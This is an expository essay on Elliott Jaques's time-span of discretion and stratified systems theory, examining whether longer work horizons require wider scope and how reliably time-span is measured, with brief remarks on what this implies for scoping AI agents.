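# Time-span of discretion as evidence that horizon and scope grow together

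## What time-span of discretion is and what it is said to show

Time-span of discretion measures how much responsibility a job carries. It is the length of the longest task that the jobholder must carry through on their own judgment, counted from the day the manager assigns the task to the day the manager wants it finished. Elliott Jaques (1917–2003), a Canadian trained in medicine, social science and psychoanalysis, devised the measure in the 1950s while advising a London engineering firm. According to Gorman's *Elliott Jaques* (2018), the main puzzle of his career was how far organizations divide into layers that match the work with the mental capacity of the managers who answer for it. Jaques came to believe that every large organization has the same levels, and that people at higher levels handle longer tasks and also carry wider responsibility.

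Nearly all the evidence on whether longer time horizons go with wider scope comes from people in jobs. The question also matters for AI agents (software systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), because developers keep giving them longer tasks and someone has to decide how much they should be able to access or change.

### The pay disputes at Glacier

Jaques led a research project at the Glacier Metal Company, which made metal parts in north London, and worked under its chairman and managing director, Wilfred Brown. The Global Organization Design Society, an association that promotes Jaques's ideas, dates the project from 1948 to 1965. Like most industrial firms, Glacier had recurrent conflicts over pay differentials, the gaps in pay between groups of employees. It already used job evaluation, in which an analyst gives each job points for factors such as skill, effort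 and working conditions and converts the total into a rate of pay. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, an American evaluation with the same title as Jaques's first book on the subject, report that the scheme worked well enough in normal times but tended to fail in critical ones. Jaques rejected job evaluation altogether and looked for a new measure.

Jaques (1956) gives his reasons in the opening chapter of the earlier book, *Measurement of Responsibility*. Pay could be measured in money, he wrote, but nobody had an equivalent scale for the level of work. When one group complained of losing ground to another, both sides had to assume that the two groups' work had stayed the same, and neither side could check. None of the usual yardsticks he listed let a negotiator compare postmen with milkmen, or invoice clerks with draughtsmen. Working to fine tolerances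 is less demanding than it sounds when an automatic gauge does the checking. Training is hard to compare when one person has served a five-year apprenticeship, another has a four-year degree and a third has ten years on the job.

Jaques rejected several measures of responsibility, including the number of subordinates, the value of the materials and the complexity of the work. A junior foreman with several subordinates does not necessarily have a bigger job than a designer who works alone on a new machine tool, and competent judges often disagree about whether a given task is complex or routine. The rejected measures all roughly describe how wide a job is, so Jaques built a measure that leaves width out. Whether long jobs are also wide ones therefore has to be checked against evidence, since it does not follow from the definition.

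Jaques said he got the idea of using time from three shop stewards, according to *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, a strategy+business profile published when he was 83. They came to him one morning having worked out that the firm reckoned an operator's pay by the hour, a junior officer's by the week, a manager's by the month and an executive's by the year. Jaques took up to two years to turn the remark into time-span. He was telling the story half a century later, but the argument for time-span doesn't depend on it. The 1956 book, which Jaques called an interim report from a single firm, introduced the method, and *Equitable Payment* (1961) elaborated it. His *Time-Span Handbook* (1964) gave worked examples from roles at all levels and a corresponding scale of payments in pounds sterling. Much of his early case for the measure rested on felt-fair pay, the pay that job holders privately say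 would be fair for their work.

### Discretion, task and time-span

Jaques defined employment work as applying knowledge and exercising discretion within limits that the manager and higher authority set. Every job therefore has two parts. The prescribed part is what the holder must do to a specification that somebody else can check. The discretionary part is the rest, where outside controls leave a choice and the holder has to use judgment.

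Laner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an errand. A foreman needs a special wrench to replace a broken one and thinks of sending a newly hired junior operator to buy it. He specifies the size, the quality, the price range, perhaps the make, the route and the hour by which he wants it. Each instruction takes a choice away from the junior, provided the foreman can check whether the junior obeyed. If he cannot say beforehand exactly which tool will do, or where to find it, the errand calls for judgment, and he has to send someone with more experience or go himself.

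In time-span measurement, a task has an objective, a time of assignment and a target date for completion. "Look after maintenance" is a duty but not a task, since it never ends. If the foreman sends an experienced operator to buy the wrench at nine o'clock and wants it by noon, that task has a time-span of three hours. If the same operator must also have a worn machine running properly again by the end of next week, and has to decide when to work on it and when to leave it for something else, the time-span of his role is about two weeks, however many shorter tasks he does in the meantime.

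Jaques noticed that job holders and their supervisors both thought of discretion as the absence of checking and intervention. If that is right, the length of time a manager leaves a subordinate alone should indicate how much discretion the subordinate has. Laner and colleagues treat it as a working hypothesis that the two are proportional, which seems fair because nobody can measure the amount of discretion directly. In 1956 Jaques measured the time up to the point where slightly substandard judgment would have accumulated enough for the manager to notice. By 1964 he measured it up to the target completion date, and later researchers, including those who worked for the US Army, mostly followed him.

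Time-span counts calendar time, so a purchasing manager who needs three months to finalize a contract may spend most of that time waiting for other people. (The METR time horizon, a common yardstick for AI agents, instead counts the time a human expert would need for the task.) Time-span also reflects the longest task in a role rather than the typical one. Jaques found a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all of which concerned planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant. None concerned running the plant, which took up most of the manager's time and attention. So a role can get its long time-span from one part of the job and its wide responsibility from another.

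Time-span is a property of the role. Saffo (2011), in *Time Span of Discretion*, a short account for general readers, instead describes it as the length of the longest task an individual can successfully undertake, which is a capacity of a person. Jaques believed that people have such a capacity and that it grows over a lifetime, but he called it time-horizon. The two can differ, because a capable person can hold a job with short tasks.

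### The seven strata

From the 1970s, Jaques described hierarchies as made up of strata, levels of work whose boundaries fall at the same time-spans everywhere. *Hierarchical Layering*, a summary of his later books, gives the boundaries as one day, three months, one year, two years, five years, ten years and twenty years. He thought these were real breaks, like those between layers of rock, and that a well-designed organization has exactly one level of management in each stratum. His general account is called stratified systems theory. T. Owen Jacobs, who headed research on executive development at the US Army Research Institute, worked with him to apply it to the Army.

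The time-spans in the table below are Jaques's. Most of the typical civilian roles come from his 1976 book, as his Brunel University colleagues Rowbottom and Billis report them in *Organisational Design*. The Army units come from *Program Management Offices* (Rigby and Harris, 1987), a study of the offices that manage the Army's purchases of weapons and equipment. The last column paraphrases the work levels that Rowbottom and Billis defined themselves.

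| Stratum | Time-span | Typical civilian role | Army unit | Breadth of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Shop-floor operator, clerk, working supervisor | Platoon | Separate jobs, each with a result known beforehand |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager | Company | One case at a time, where the holder must find out what the case needs |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Department head, middle manager | Battalion | A continuing flow of cases, present and future, with given staff and equipment |
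| IV | 2 to 5 years | Plant manager, other senior manager | Brigade | A complete range of products or services for a whole territory |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Chief executive of a major operating company | Division | A general field of need, such as furniture as opposed to kitchen chairs |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | Chief executive of a group of companies | Corps | Several fields of need, or one field in several territories, run as one system |
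| VII | 20 years and over | Chief executive of a major corporation | Army | A field so large that it takes whole groups of such organizations to cover it |

The table's pairing of time-span with breadth rests on expert opinion. Rowbottom and Billis defined their levels by the range of objectives and circumstances in the work, and left time out because they had found time measures hard to use in practice. They then judged that their levels effectively equate with those of Jaques. They did not time a set of jobs, score the same jobs for breadth and compare the results. They write that collecting data about existing jobs could not simply prove the scheme, because the people concerned are so often confused about what a job is meant to involve. They call the levels models and propose to test them by their practical usefulness. That test may be good enough for a consultant redesigning a hospital,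 but it does not establish that time-span and breadth rise together.

Their last column is still useful because it separates breadth from headcount. A senior hospital doctor may work at the third level while seeing patients in person, and such high-level jobs can involve little or no management.

The Army versions keep Jaques's time boundaries and add a stronger claim about breadth. Rigby and Harris group the strata into domains. In the production domain, from platoon to battalion, leaders run face-to-face units within limits set by the larger system. Brigade and division make up the organizational domain, where a leader runs a whole, bounded system and adapts it to its environment. Corps and Army make up the systems domain, which they describe as operating in "a nearly unbounded world environment"; leaders there choose among possible futures, win agreement on them and gather the resources.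 This scheme makes wide scope part of the definition of a high stratum. A researcher who uses this description to place a general in Stratum VII cannot then count the general's worldwide scope as a finding, because the description already includes it.

Jacobs later gave up the seven levels. In a 2006 interview, the Global Organization Design Society's *A Different Interpretation of Elliott Jacques' Levels of Work*, he said that there are probably three broad bands. These closely follow the old domains, with the first running up to about battalion, the second covering brigade and division, and the third covering lieutenant generals and generals. He also recalled a corps commander who insisted that the time horizon of his work was two years, but who said something like fifteen when Jacobs asked about the infrastructure of the installation he commanded. Jacobs attributes the short answers to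 habit, since officers think of the length of their command and of training cycles that lasted about two years. Jaques instead added an eighth stratum, of fifty to a hundred years, for the heads of the very largest corporations. The number of levels does not affect whether breadth increases at higher levels.

### Horizon and scope

Horizon is the calendar time between now and the outcome a person or agent is working towards. The time-span of a role is the horizon of its longest discretionary task. An officer may have visions or worries that reach further ahead than any task a superior has assigned, so asking leaders how far ahead they look does not necessarily measure time-span.

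Scope is how much of the world a role or task involves. No single number fully describes it, and studies have used at least four different measures.

The resources a person controls are the easiest part of scope to count. Laner and colleagues describe a measure, developed by one of them, that amounts to a resource span: the total resources a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking how well the subordinate is using them. It includes the working time of the holder and everyone below, the services of other departments, equipment, buildings and supplies, all in dollars. The idea came from Jaques, who in 1956 had estimated the resources under a person's control during the time-span of the role, for posts from one day to ten years. The measure has a drawback for comparing scope with horizon, because it grows with the length of the interval even if the job gets no wider. A team that costs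 $10,000 a week spends $20,000 in a fortnight and about half a million in a year. An annual budget avoids this problem because it always covers the same length of time.

Scope can also mean the number of units a person has to coordinate, whether or not the person commands them. Some program management offices, for example, consist of one person who integrates a program across departments that report to someone else. Rigby and Harris's signs of a task's level include the number of organizational elements involved, uncertainty, the number of feasible courses of action and the time to completion. Because time is one of these signs, a score that combines them could not show that time is correlated with the others.

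Scope can also be measured by how many kinds of causal factor a person must understand to do the job. *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* gives Jaques's view that a task's complexity lies in the number, variety and rate of change of its variables and in how closely they are interwoven. Of these, variety is the one that concerns scope. A process engineer may follow two hundred temperatures and pressures without ever having to consider political events. By contrast, the private-sector managers at Strata VI and VII whom Jacobs describes in *Military Applications of Stratified Systems Theory* took account of political, economic, social and technological developments when deciding where their organizations should go.

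Finally, the person deals with outside parties, such as customers, suppliers, regulators, legislators and allied forces. Organizational researchers call this boundary spanning when it is part of the job. It overlaps with the slightly broader notion of world engagement, which covers both acting on people and systems outside the immediate task and drawing information from them. An analyst who reads foreign newspapers but meets nobody has some world engagement but no boundary spanning.

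These measures can give different results for the same job. A sales representative may deal with outside parties every day but control only a car. Jaques's lone designer has no units to coordinate but may need to understand metallurgy, manufacturing cost and the habits of machine operators. So a study that links horizon to one measure of scope has not shown that horizon is linked to the others. For AI agents, the causal factors and the outside parties are probably the most important measures, because they affect what an agent must know and whom it must reach.

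### Three claims to keep apart

The most modest claim about horizon and scope is that human roles with longer horizons also tend to have wider scope. Anyone can test this by measuring the two separately in the same set of jobs, but stratified systems theory does not automatically supply separate measures. Its basic proposition, as Jacobs states it, is that time-span measures the level of work. The assumption that the complexity of work could also be measured independently of time-span came later. Without an independent measure, a researcher would infer level from time-span and scope from level, which would guarantee that horizon and scope agreed. Even a sound correlation would not establish its cause. Firms give senior people longer plans, bigger budgets, more departments and more visitors, and things that all rise with rank will correlate whether or not they have any other connection.

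The claim that a long horizon *requires* wide scope is much stronger than the claim that the two occur together. It means that a person with a ten-year task could not complete it without dealing with more of the world than a person with a ten-day task. Roles with a long horizon and narrow scope count directly against the stronger claim, while the weaker one can be true despite a fair number of them. The stronger claim can also be read as a strict rule or only as a strong tendency, and a few clear exceptions would refute the rule but would be only slight evidence against the tendency. An ambulance dispatcher coordinates many units and talks to strangers all night on a horizon of minutes, which shows that wide scope does not require a long horizon but has no bearing on whether a long horizon requires wide scope.

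The remaining claim, that the same holds for AI agents, does not follow from the other two. If something in long tasks themselves requires wide scope, any agent that takes on such a task will presumably need it too. But if the pattern comes from how firms divide work and promote people, it may not carry over to a machine that has no career and that its operators can place in any arrangement they like. If the claim is true, nobody can give an agent long tasks and keep it to a narrow domain, so developers who rely on a narrow domain as a safeguard would lose it as the tasks grew longer.

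## Theoretical reasons to expect longer horizons to need wider scope

Jacobs and Jaques tried to explain why longer tasks would require wider scope by looking at what a leader has to understand. Herbert Simon's work on nested systems suggests another possible reason. Delegation would explain the link in the opposite direction, since people with wide jobs would end up with long tasks because they have to wait for everyone else's work.

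### The causal-map argument

*Models and Theories of Executive Leadership* (Zaccaro, 1996), written for the US Army Research Institute, reviews an argument that Jacobs and Jaques made in papers of 1987 and 1990. They start from the idea that an organization depends on its environment for information, materials and energy, and eventually dies if it uses these faster than it acquires them. Its leader therefore has to choose a direction in which it can survive. That requires a causal map, a mental model of which factors affect which outcomes, and the map must be as complex as the environment it represents. Leaders at higher levels work in more complex environments and further into the future, so they need larger maps.

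The claim that the map must match the environment draws on W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety limits how well any controller can hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose a machine can develop six faults, the operator knows two repairs, and neither repair gives the same result for two different faults. The operator has to use one of the repairs for at least three faults, so the six faults will lead to at least three different results. To get the same good result every time, the operator needs at least six repairs. Under the same assumption about responses, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes.

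Ashby's law is about the variety of responses, but Jacobs and Jaques apply it to understanding. That seems fair, since a leader who cannot tell two situations apart cannot respond to them differently. However, the law does not include time, and an ambulance dispatcher may need as much variety in one night as a planner does in twenty years.

Zaccaro gives five reasons why senior leaders need more complex maps. The only one about time is that the causes of an event lie further back, which makes them harder to notice and connect. The other four are that senior leaders deal with more causal factors, that these factors are linked in more intricate ways, that several causal chains run at once, and that executives of other organizations have strategies of their own. These four would apply to anyone who runs a large organization exposed to its environment, however long their longest task is. So most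 of the argument explains why *rank* brings scope. It still needs a premise that connects scope to the horizon itself, which Zaccaro states only briefly: time-spans that reach far into the future "obviously contain significant information load, diversity, and ambiguity".

Probability explains part of why longer horizons need wider scope. Suppose a factory's main supplier has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. Someone with a one-month task can reasonably ignore the risk. Over a year the chance of failure is about 11%, and over ten years it is about 70%, so a ten-year plan needs either a second supplier or somebody to watch the first. The same goes for a change in the law or a competitor's new product. As the horizon lengthens, more of these rare events become likely enough to need attention. The number of possible links between them grows even faster, since five factors form 10 pairs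 and twenty form 190.

The premise about survival also connects scope with time. A team with a year's budget can work on a one-year task without asking anyone outside for more money. A ten-year task outlasts that budget, so somebody has to get it renewed, though not necessarily the person who does the task.

Neither point makes wider scope inevitable. Events that cannot affect the task add nothing to the leader's map, however long the task lasts. Some disturbances also matter less over a long period because they cancel out. A shop's takings, for example, can vary widely from day to day while the yearly total hardly changes. Finally, Simon's "empty world hypothesis" holds that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. If Simon was right, the map may have to grow with the horizon, but much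 more slowly than the number of possible pairs of factors.

### Fast parts and slow wholes

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a different reason to connect long periods with wide systems. He argued that most complex systems consist of parts within parts, and that the components of one part interact more strongly with each other than with the components of another. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, but in the long run it depends on their overall state, though not on their details.

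Simon's illustration is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. He thought department boundaries play much the same role in organizations as the walls between rooms.

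Ando and Simon (1961) formalized the idea mathematically in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. The independent subsystems describe the system's short-run behavior, and the aggregate system describes its long-run behavior.

For example, two repair shops, A and B, each have two benches with jobs waiting. Work moves easily between benches in the same shop, so the difference between their backlogs halves every day. Little work moves between the shops, so each shop's average backlog per bench moves towards the other's by only 1% of the difference each day. For simplicity, new jobs arrive exactly as fast as the shops finish old ones. Shop A starts with 80 jobs at one bench and 120 at the other, and shop B starts with 180 and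 220.

| Day | First bench in A | Second bench in A | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 91 | 111 | 101 | 199 |
| 5 | 104 | 105 | 105 | 195 |
| 30 | 123 | 123 | 123 | 177 |
| 200 | 149 | 149 | 149 | 151 |

A manager of shop A who knows nothing about shop B will expect A's average to stay at 100. For a plan that covers the working week, this is off by only about five jobs, and the difference between the manager's own two benches matters more. Over 200 days the error is 49 jobs, and the difference between the benches no longer matters. The manager now needs to know shop B's average, but whether B's benches start with 180 and 220 jobs or with 100 and 300 makes no difference to A.

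The same arithmetic applies to changing the outcome. If the manager pays for overtime and clears 40 jobs from each bench in A on the first day, the average in A drops from 100 to 60. But the level at which both shops eventually settle falls only from 150 to 130, because half the gain goes to B. With ten equal shops, A would keep a tenth of the gain, or four jobs per bench. Moving the long-run level requires acting on all the shops, which is why a person who influences slow variables tends to work across units.

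The manager of A can get round this, however, by clearing whatever arrives from B. That takes one extra job per bench on the first day and about 87 per bench over 200 days. The manager needs spare capacity to do it, but doesn't need to know that shop B exists. So someone working to a long horizon needs to know about other units when they have to predict the outcome far ahead or commit to it with little slack, but needs to know much less when they can correct course along the way.

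Simon's reasoning also implies a different kind of wide scope from the one Jacobs and Jaques describe. In their account, the long-range planner needs to consider more factors with more links between them. In the repair-shop example, the long-range planner needs to cover more units but can know less about each. The number of variables falls from four benches to two averages, and eventually to one common level. Every variable is a backlog, so the example adds no new kinds of causal factor. Near-decomposability is therefore a reason to expect long horizons to involve coordinating more units, but not to expect a ten-year planner to need politics or sociology, unless those happen to govern the slow variables.

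Organizations may not behave like the building. Simon reported as a general belief, without data, that executives plan further ahead the higher they stand. He thought they probably also have longer interactions with each other, at longer intervals. He pointed out that near-decomposability is a demanding condition, though common in nature, and that the economy only partly meets it because household consumption has strong links with most industries. A firm with such links needs a wide scope even when it plans only for next month.

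### Delegation as the cause of long horizons

A manager's long task usually contains the shorter tasks of subordinates. Laner and colleagues modeled organizations this way, as nested control loops in which each level allocates work to the level below and reviews its progress. The manager's loop has to run more slowly than the loops inside it, because the manager has nothing to review until subordinates have done some of the work.

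Suppose a production director must open a new assembly line. Design takes six months, purchasing five, installation four and training three. If each department has to wait for the one before, the director's task takes eighteen months, although nobody else's takes more than six. If all four could work at the same time, the director would need six months plus the time to fit the parts together. Here wide scope produces the long horizon, because the director's job covers four departments that must work in sequence. Longer tasks would therefore go with wider ones even if long tasks did not themselves require breadth.

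This argument has different practical consequences from the causal-map argument. If long tasks require breadth, a company that gives someone a longer deadline must also give that person more contacts and information. If breadth merely lengthens tasks, the company can extend a specialist's deadline without changing the rest of the job. Telling these possibilities apart would require changing the length of the task while keeping the number of units the same, or changing the number of units while keeping the deadline the same.

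Managers could strengthen the effect through the time limits they set. Ivanov's *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, a sympathetic account of Jaques's theory, notes that managers decide these limits. A manager may well allow more time in a wide job because the results take longer to show. In a 2005 interview, the Global Organization Design Society's *Time Span of Discretion and Levels of Work*, Ralph Rowbottom recalled that when the answer was unclear, one had to ask the manager to make a decision. He objected that this was not measurement.

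Delegation also depends partly on a human limitation. Simon observed that a person processes information mostly in series and can carry on only one conversation at a time, which limits how many people they can deal with directly. Someone whose job covers four departments therefore has to hand out work and wait for it. A worker without that limit might do all four parts alone, and would then have the same deadline but nobody to coordinate.

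Delegation cannot explain long tasks in senior jobs that involve little or no management, such as that of the senior hospital doctor. Rowbottom and Billis did not record how long the tasks in these jobs take. If they take two years or more, something other than waiting for subordinates must explain their length.

### Breadth in the definition of the levels

Horizon and scope go together partly by definition, because stratified systems theory and the Army scheme of domains both describe each level by its horizon and its scope.

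Rowbottom and David Billis seem to avoid this problem, because they define their levels of work, first published in 1977, by the expected scope of the output rather than by time. In another interview with the Global Organization Design Society, Rowbottom credited Billis with asking what work a level requires, where Jaques had asked what kind of mind it requires. The answers came to Rowbottom "almost in one evening", and the two then worked on the ideas for about a year. In their scheme, cleaning a room is first-level work because somebody can specify the result in advance. Repairing a faulty machine is second-level work when the worker has to decide what counts as satisfactory. Setting up a system to handle all such cases is third-level work.

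Rowbottom and Billis define these levels by breadth, but their definitions also depend partly on time, which weakens agreement between the levels and separately measured time-spans as evidence. Third-level workers must provide for future needs as well as current ones. The fourth level includes investment in plant and buildings, and the fifth includes long-term strategies and the assessment of long-term economic trends. A rater who follows these descriptions will probably place jobs with long tasks higher, even without asking about deadlines. A clean test would need a measure of breadth that leaves out the future, such as the number of departments or outside bodies that the jobholder deals with in an ordinary month.

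In the 2005 interview, Rowbottom said it would be useless to tell a puzzled manager to work at a time-span of eighteen months. It would be far better, he said, to ask for a system that keeps a whole class of problems under control, because the manager would then know what to do. His remark suggests that a time limit doesn't determine the scope of a job. A manager with eighteen months might design a procedure for a whole department or rebuild one difficult machine.

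### Long plans in turbulent settings

Siegfried Streufert and Robert Swezey, psychologists who studied how managers process information, questioned whether senior people should plan so far ahead. Zaccaro reports their view that managers succeed when the complexity of their thinking matches the complexity of their surroundings, an idea close to requisite variety. But they did not assume that everyone at the top faces the same conditions. An environment can be stable or turbulent, uniform or diverse, organized or random, and in a simple setting an executive who considers every contingency may do worse than one who decides without doing so.

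In 1986 they applied this to time-span. They accepted that longer time-spans call for more complex thinking, but argued that long-range planning is useful mainly in stable environments, where a manager does not have to make quick decisions that each depend on the result of the last. In a fluid environment it becomes overplanning. They considered even five-year strategic plans unproductive, because they tend to be inflexible and rest on assumptions that soon go out of date.

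Proponents of stratified systems theory reply that time-span is only a maximum, so a chief executive with a twenty-year task may still spend most days on matters that will be finished within days. This answers the charge that the theory turns executives into full-time planners, but it does not fully answer the objection, since Streufert and Swezey could say that the twenty-year task is itself a mistake in a turbulent industry.

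A better defence is that some commitments last a long time whether or not anyone can predict their results. Jacobs points out that very large organizations have to make major purchases that rule out the alternatives for years or even decades. An army that buys the wrong vehicle is stuck with it, however turbulent the world is. Its leaders need a long horizon because they cannot easily reverse the purchase, but they can still revise the detailed plan every year. So the objection applies more to long, fixed plans than to long horizons.

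People at the top of a firm may have both longer tasks and wider scope than people below them. But if Streufert and Swezey are even partly right, longer horizons could go with narrower scope when we compare different firms. A water company can plan pipes for thirty years because demand and technology change slowly, while a fashion company plans for a season and watches celebrities, competitors, exchange rates and the weather. A researcher who pooled jobs from both industries might find little connection between horizon and scope, even if the two rose together inside each company.

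### A long task in a sealed, stable domain

These accounts differ most clearly about a task that is long but isolated from the rest of the world. A domain is sealed if nothing outside it can affect the result, and stable if the relevant factors and their connections do not change during the work. Suppose a library asks a scholar to index every word in a fixed collection of ancient texts. It specifies the format, allows eight years, and does not check the work before the end. It also guarantees the scholar's salary, so nobody has to raise money.

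The causal-map argument gives no reason to expect the scholar's scope to widen as the deadline gets later. The extra years bring no new outside factors, since no supplier can fail and no competitor can change the texts. The scholar does need more foresight within the task, and so a more detailed map of the same domain, because a careless rule about variant spellings in the first month may cause trouble in the sixth year.

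If domains are nearly decomposable, we should expect scope to widen somewhat as the horizon lengthens, but only up to the edge of the domain. In the first week the scholar can treat one author's works separately. Over eight years the conventions for different authors have to fit together, so the scholar must consider the whole collection. A longer horizon would not widen the scope beyond that, just as the insulated outside walls of Simon's building keep the weather out however long one waits.

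On the delegation account, scope depends on how the library staffs the project, so wider scope can go with a shorter horizon. A scholar who works alone for eight years has no one to coordinate. If the library hires twenty assistants to work in parallel, the scholar has twenty people to coordinate and may finish in one year.

The job would also rank differently in the two systems of levels. Its time-span of eight years puts it in Stratum V, alongside the chief executive of a major operating company. By Rowbottom and Billis's standards, an index to a set specification belongs at the first level, or at the second if the scholar has to judge what each passage needs. Streufert and Swezey would consider this an ideal setting for long-range planning, because the plan's assumptions would never go out of date. If long tasks persist mainly in such settings, some of the longest horizons should belong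 to people with rather narrow jobs.

Few real jobs are sealed as tightly as this, but organizations do partly seal some of them. Jaques interviewed senior officers who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. According to Jacobs, Jaques found that lieutenant generals screened their subordinates from outside disturbances, giving them a "quasi-stable situation" in which to carry out plans of six to eight years. The subordinates were also senior officers with large programs, so their work was narrow only by comparison. Their plans still required the wider scope, but their superiors handled many of the events that might have upset those plans. The lieutenant generals worked twelve years or more ahead, and they had to settle political, economic, social and technical uncertainties before anyone could draw up a firm plan for the next six to eight years.

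## How a role's time-span is measured by interview, and how reliably

To test these explanations, an analyst must first find out how long the longest task in each job takes. Job descriptions rarely include this and most managers have never thought about it, so the analyst has to work it out by interviewing the manager. Laner and colleagues tried the method for about eighteen months in several industrial plants in the San Francisco Bay area, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They concluded that it was a valuable tool, especially for managerial jobs, but also found several ways it can give a wrong answer.

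### The interview

The analyst first learns what the organization does, who reports to whom and how work passes between departments. The analyst then explains to the manager what counts as a task, which usually takes more than one attempt. Managers tend to think of their subordinates' work as a continuous flow, so they describe it in phrases such as "to deal with customers". A salesman who has to sell the product and report every three months doesn't yet have a task in Jaques's sense, because the three months are only the interval between reports and nobody has said what he should achieve by when. "Train new operators" becomes a task once the manager adds how many, to what standard and by what date.

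After listing the tasks, each with its objective, start date and target date, the manager and the analyst decide whether the role is single-task or multi-task. In a single-task role the manager decides the order of the tasks and when each one starts and ends, so the holder only has to balance speed against quality on the current task. In a multi-task role the holder has several tasks open at once and decides which to start, interrupt or hurry. A holder who keeps taking time from a long task to finish short ones may look efficient until the long task is due, which is why Jaques measured the whole role by its longest task.

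Some jobs generate tasks without the manager assigning each one. The service manager of a car dealership gets a new task whenever a customer orders a repair, and agrees the target date with the customer. A company lawyer's task begins when the brief arrives, well before the court hearing. *TimeSpan*, a conference presentation by Solaas, Kraines and Lindberg (2009), quotes Jaques's advice for such cases. He thought managers and subordinates already have an intuitive sense of the time limits, which the analyst can bring out by successive approximation, proposing extreme values and narrowing them down. In *Determining the complexity of a role*, a recorded GO Society course for consultants, a trainer recalls a manager who told him that a subordinate was always improving quality, with no deadline. The trainer asked about ten years, which was impossible, and a week, which was too short. They settled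 on eighteen months.

The analyst also has to ask who is responsible for the whole of a long project. If the manager only wants to hear how a four-year project is going, the project is a single four-year task for the subordinate. But if the manager must accept each phase before the subordinate starts the next, each phase is a separate task, and the manager is responsible for the whole project.

Plans and forecasts need similar care. By the trainer's rule, someone who has two months to write a forecast of the next eighteen months has a two-month task, because the manager can judge on delivery whether the forecaster used a sound method. Solaas and colleagues likewise warn that time-span is neither how far ahead a person must think nor how long the effects of the work last. A demographer who writes quarterly reports on the population in 2080 may need to understand a great deal about the world,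 but the job would count as having a short horizon.

### From review points to target dates

In his original method, Jaques used the term "review point" for the moment when a manager would notice slightly substandard work. It has little to do with formal appraisals. Managers usually find out indirectly, when another department complains of delays or customers return goods. Laner and colleagues warn that an analyst who doesn't know about these signals will overestimate how long a subordinate can work unchecked.

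An example from *Equitable Payment* illustrates the method. A manager in an accounting firm has a clerk who checks invoices. The manager cannot say how many invoices a day would be too few, since some take seconds and others an hour or more, so the analyst suggests numbers. The manager says one a day would be slow, a thousand impossible, five very slow and fifty very good. He wouldn't want fewer than thirty and couldn't expect more than thirty-five, so that range is the daily target.

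A clerk who checks 28 or 29 invoices a day is just below standard. After two working weeks, the clerk has checked about 285 instead of the expected 300 or more. The manager may just notice the shortfall by then, but would need another week or two to be sure something was wrong. Laner and colleagues therefore put the review point at four working weeks.

The measured time-span depends on what the analyst counts as slightly substandard. Suppose the manager steps in once the clerk is 30 invoices behind. At 28 a day, two below the minimum, that takes fifteen working days, or three weeks. At 29 a day it takes six weeks. Both rates are within the range that Laner and colleagues call marginal, but the second gives a time-span twice as long.

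Finding review points was also slow. The analyst had to follow at least two complete cycles of tasks, and one cycle could last five to seven years in a vice-president's job. Jaques therefore replaced review points in the *Time-Span Handbook* with target completion dates, which a manager can often state directly.

Jaques presented the new method as a simpler version of the old one, but Laner and colleagues point out that he also dropped several safeguards. Under the old method, the analyst had to reconcile the manager's list of tasks with the jobholder's and gave the result as a range. Under the new one, the analyst needed only the manager's account, searched only the three areas most likely to contain the longest task (regular work, development projects, and the training of new subordinates), and gave a single number. In their own trials, Laner and colleagues found that they still needed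 the jobholder's account, because managers don't know about every task that a general responsibility produces.

Target dates also work poorly for some jobs. The invoice clerk's task could last an hour, a day or a month, depending on whether the manager thinks of a difficult invoice, a daily quota or the month's 700 invoices. Consultants still fall back on something like the review point for such jobs. The GO Society trainer recalls asking Jaques about airline pilots, whose flights last a few hours. Jaques said the last pilots he had measured had a time-span of eighteen months, because it took that long for the record to show how well a pilot balanced punctuality against a smooth and reassuring flight. For a diamond cutter, who needs two or three days per stone, Jaques had found a time-span of six months.

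Time-span can mean either how long until a result is due or how long until poor work becomes noticeable. Laner and colleagues suspected that Jaques's single scale was two or three scales joined together. A plant manager with a five-year extension to build is working towards an outcome five years away, but a pilot can have a time-span of eighteen months without working towards anything that far off. A fair test of the link between horizon and scope should therefore compare multi-task jobs with each other, or at least analyze single-task and multi-task jobs separately.

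### How well interviewers agree

Laner and colleagues estimated the error in a time-span measurement at about 20% either way. They derived this figure from Jaques's rounding instructions, not from measuring the same jobs twice. Jaques told analysts to round tasks of five years or more to the nearest year, tasks of two to five years to the nearest half-year, and tasks of one to four weeks to the nearest day. Analysts could not always be that precise, so 20% is closer to a best case than to a typical error.

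Agreement was worst for single-task roles, which are mostly wage-earning jobs. Laner and colleagues knew no analyst who would defend even their own results for these jobs with complete confidence. Agreement was much better for senior jobs, partly because the rounding allows a wider margin there and probably also because senior work actually consists of assignments with dates. Laner and colleagues give no figures for the disagreement.

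In *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, Gould (1985) used interviews to study 37 posts in technical departments, such as cataloging and acquisitions, at four American libraries. He asked each jobholder about the tasks and then asked the manager about the target dates, usually over several meetings with the manager. He still failed to get a time-span for four of the seventeen professional posts. He explains that measurement fails when the supposed manager works at the same level as the subordinate or has little real authority. Specialists often have such managers and are also most likely to combine long tasks with a narrow field, so a study that drops unmeasurable jobs may lose its most informative cases.

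The 33 time-spans that Gould obtained take only seven values: two weeks, and one, two, three, six, twelve and eighteen months. Nine of the thirteen professional posts had a time-span of exactly eighteen months. Managers evidently think in round periods, and a manager who hesitates between twelve and eighteen months can change the result by half. Eight posts fell exactly on a boundary between two strata. In borderline cases Gould chose the stratum by how abstract the work seemed. He placed two nonprofessional posts with three-month time-spans in Stratum I, but a professional post with the same time-span in Stratum II. His time-spans may still be sound, but his strata partly reflect his view of the work.

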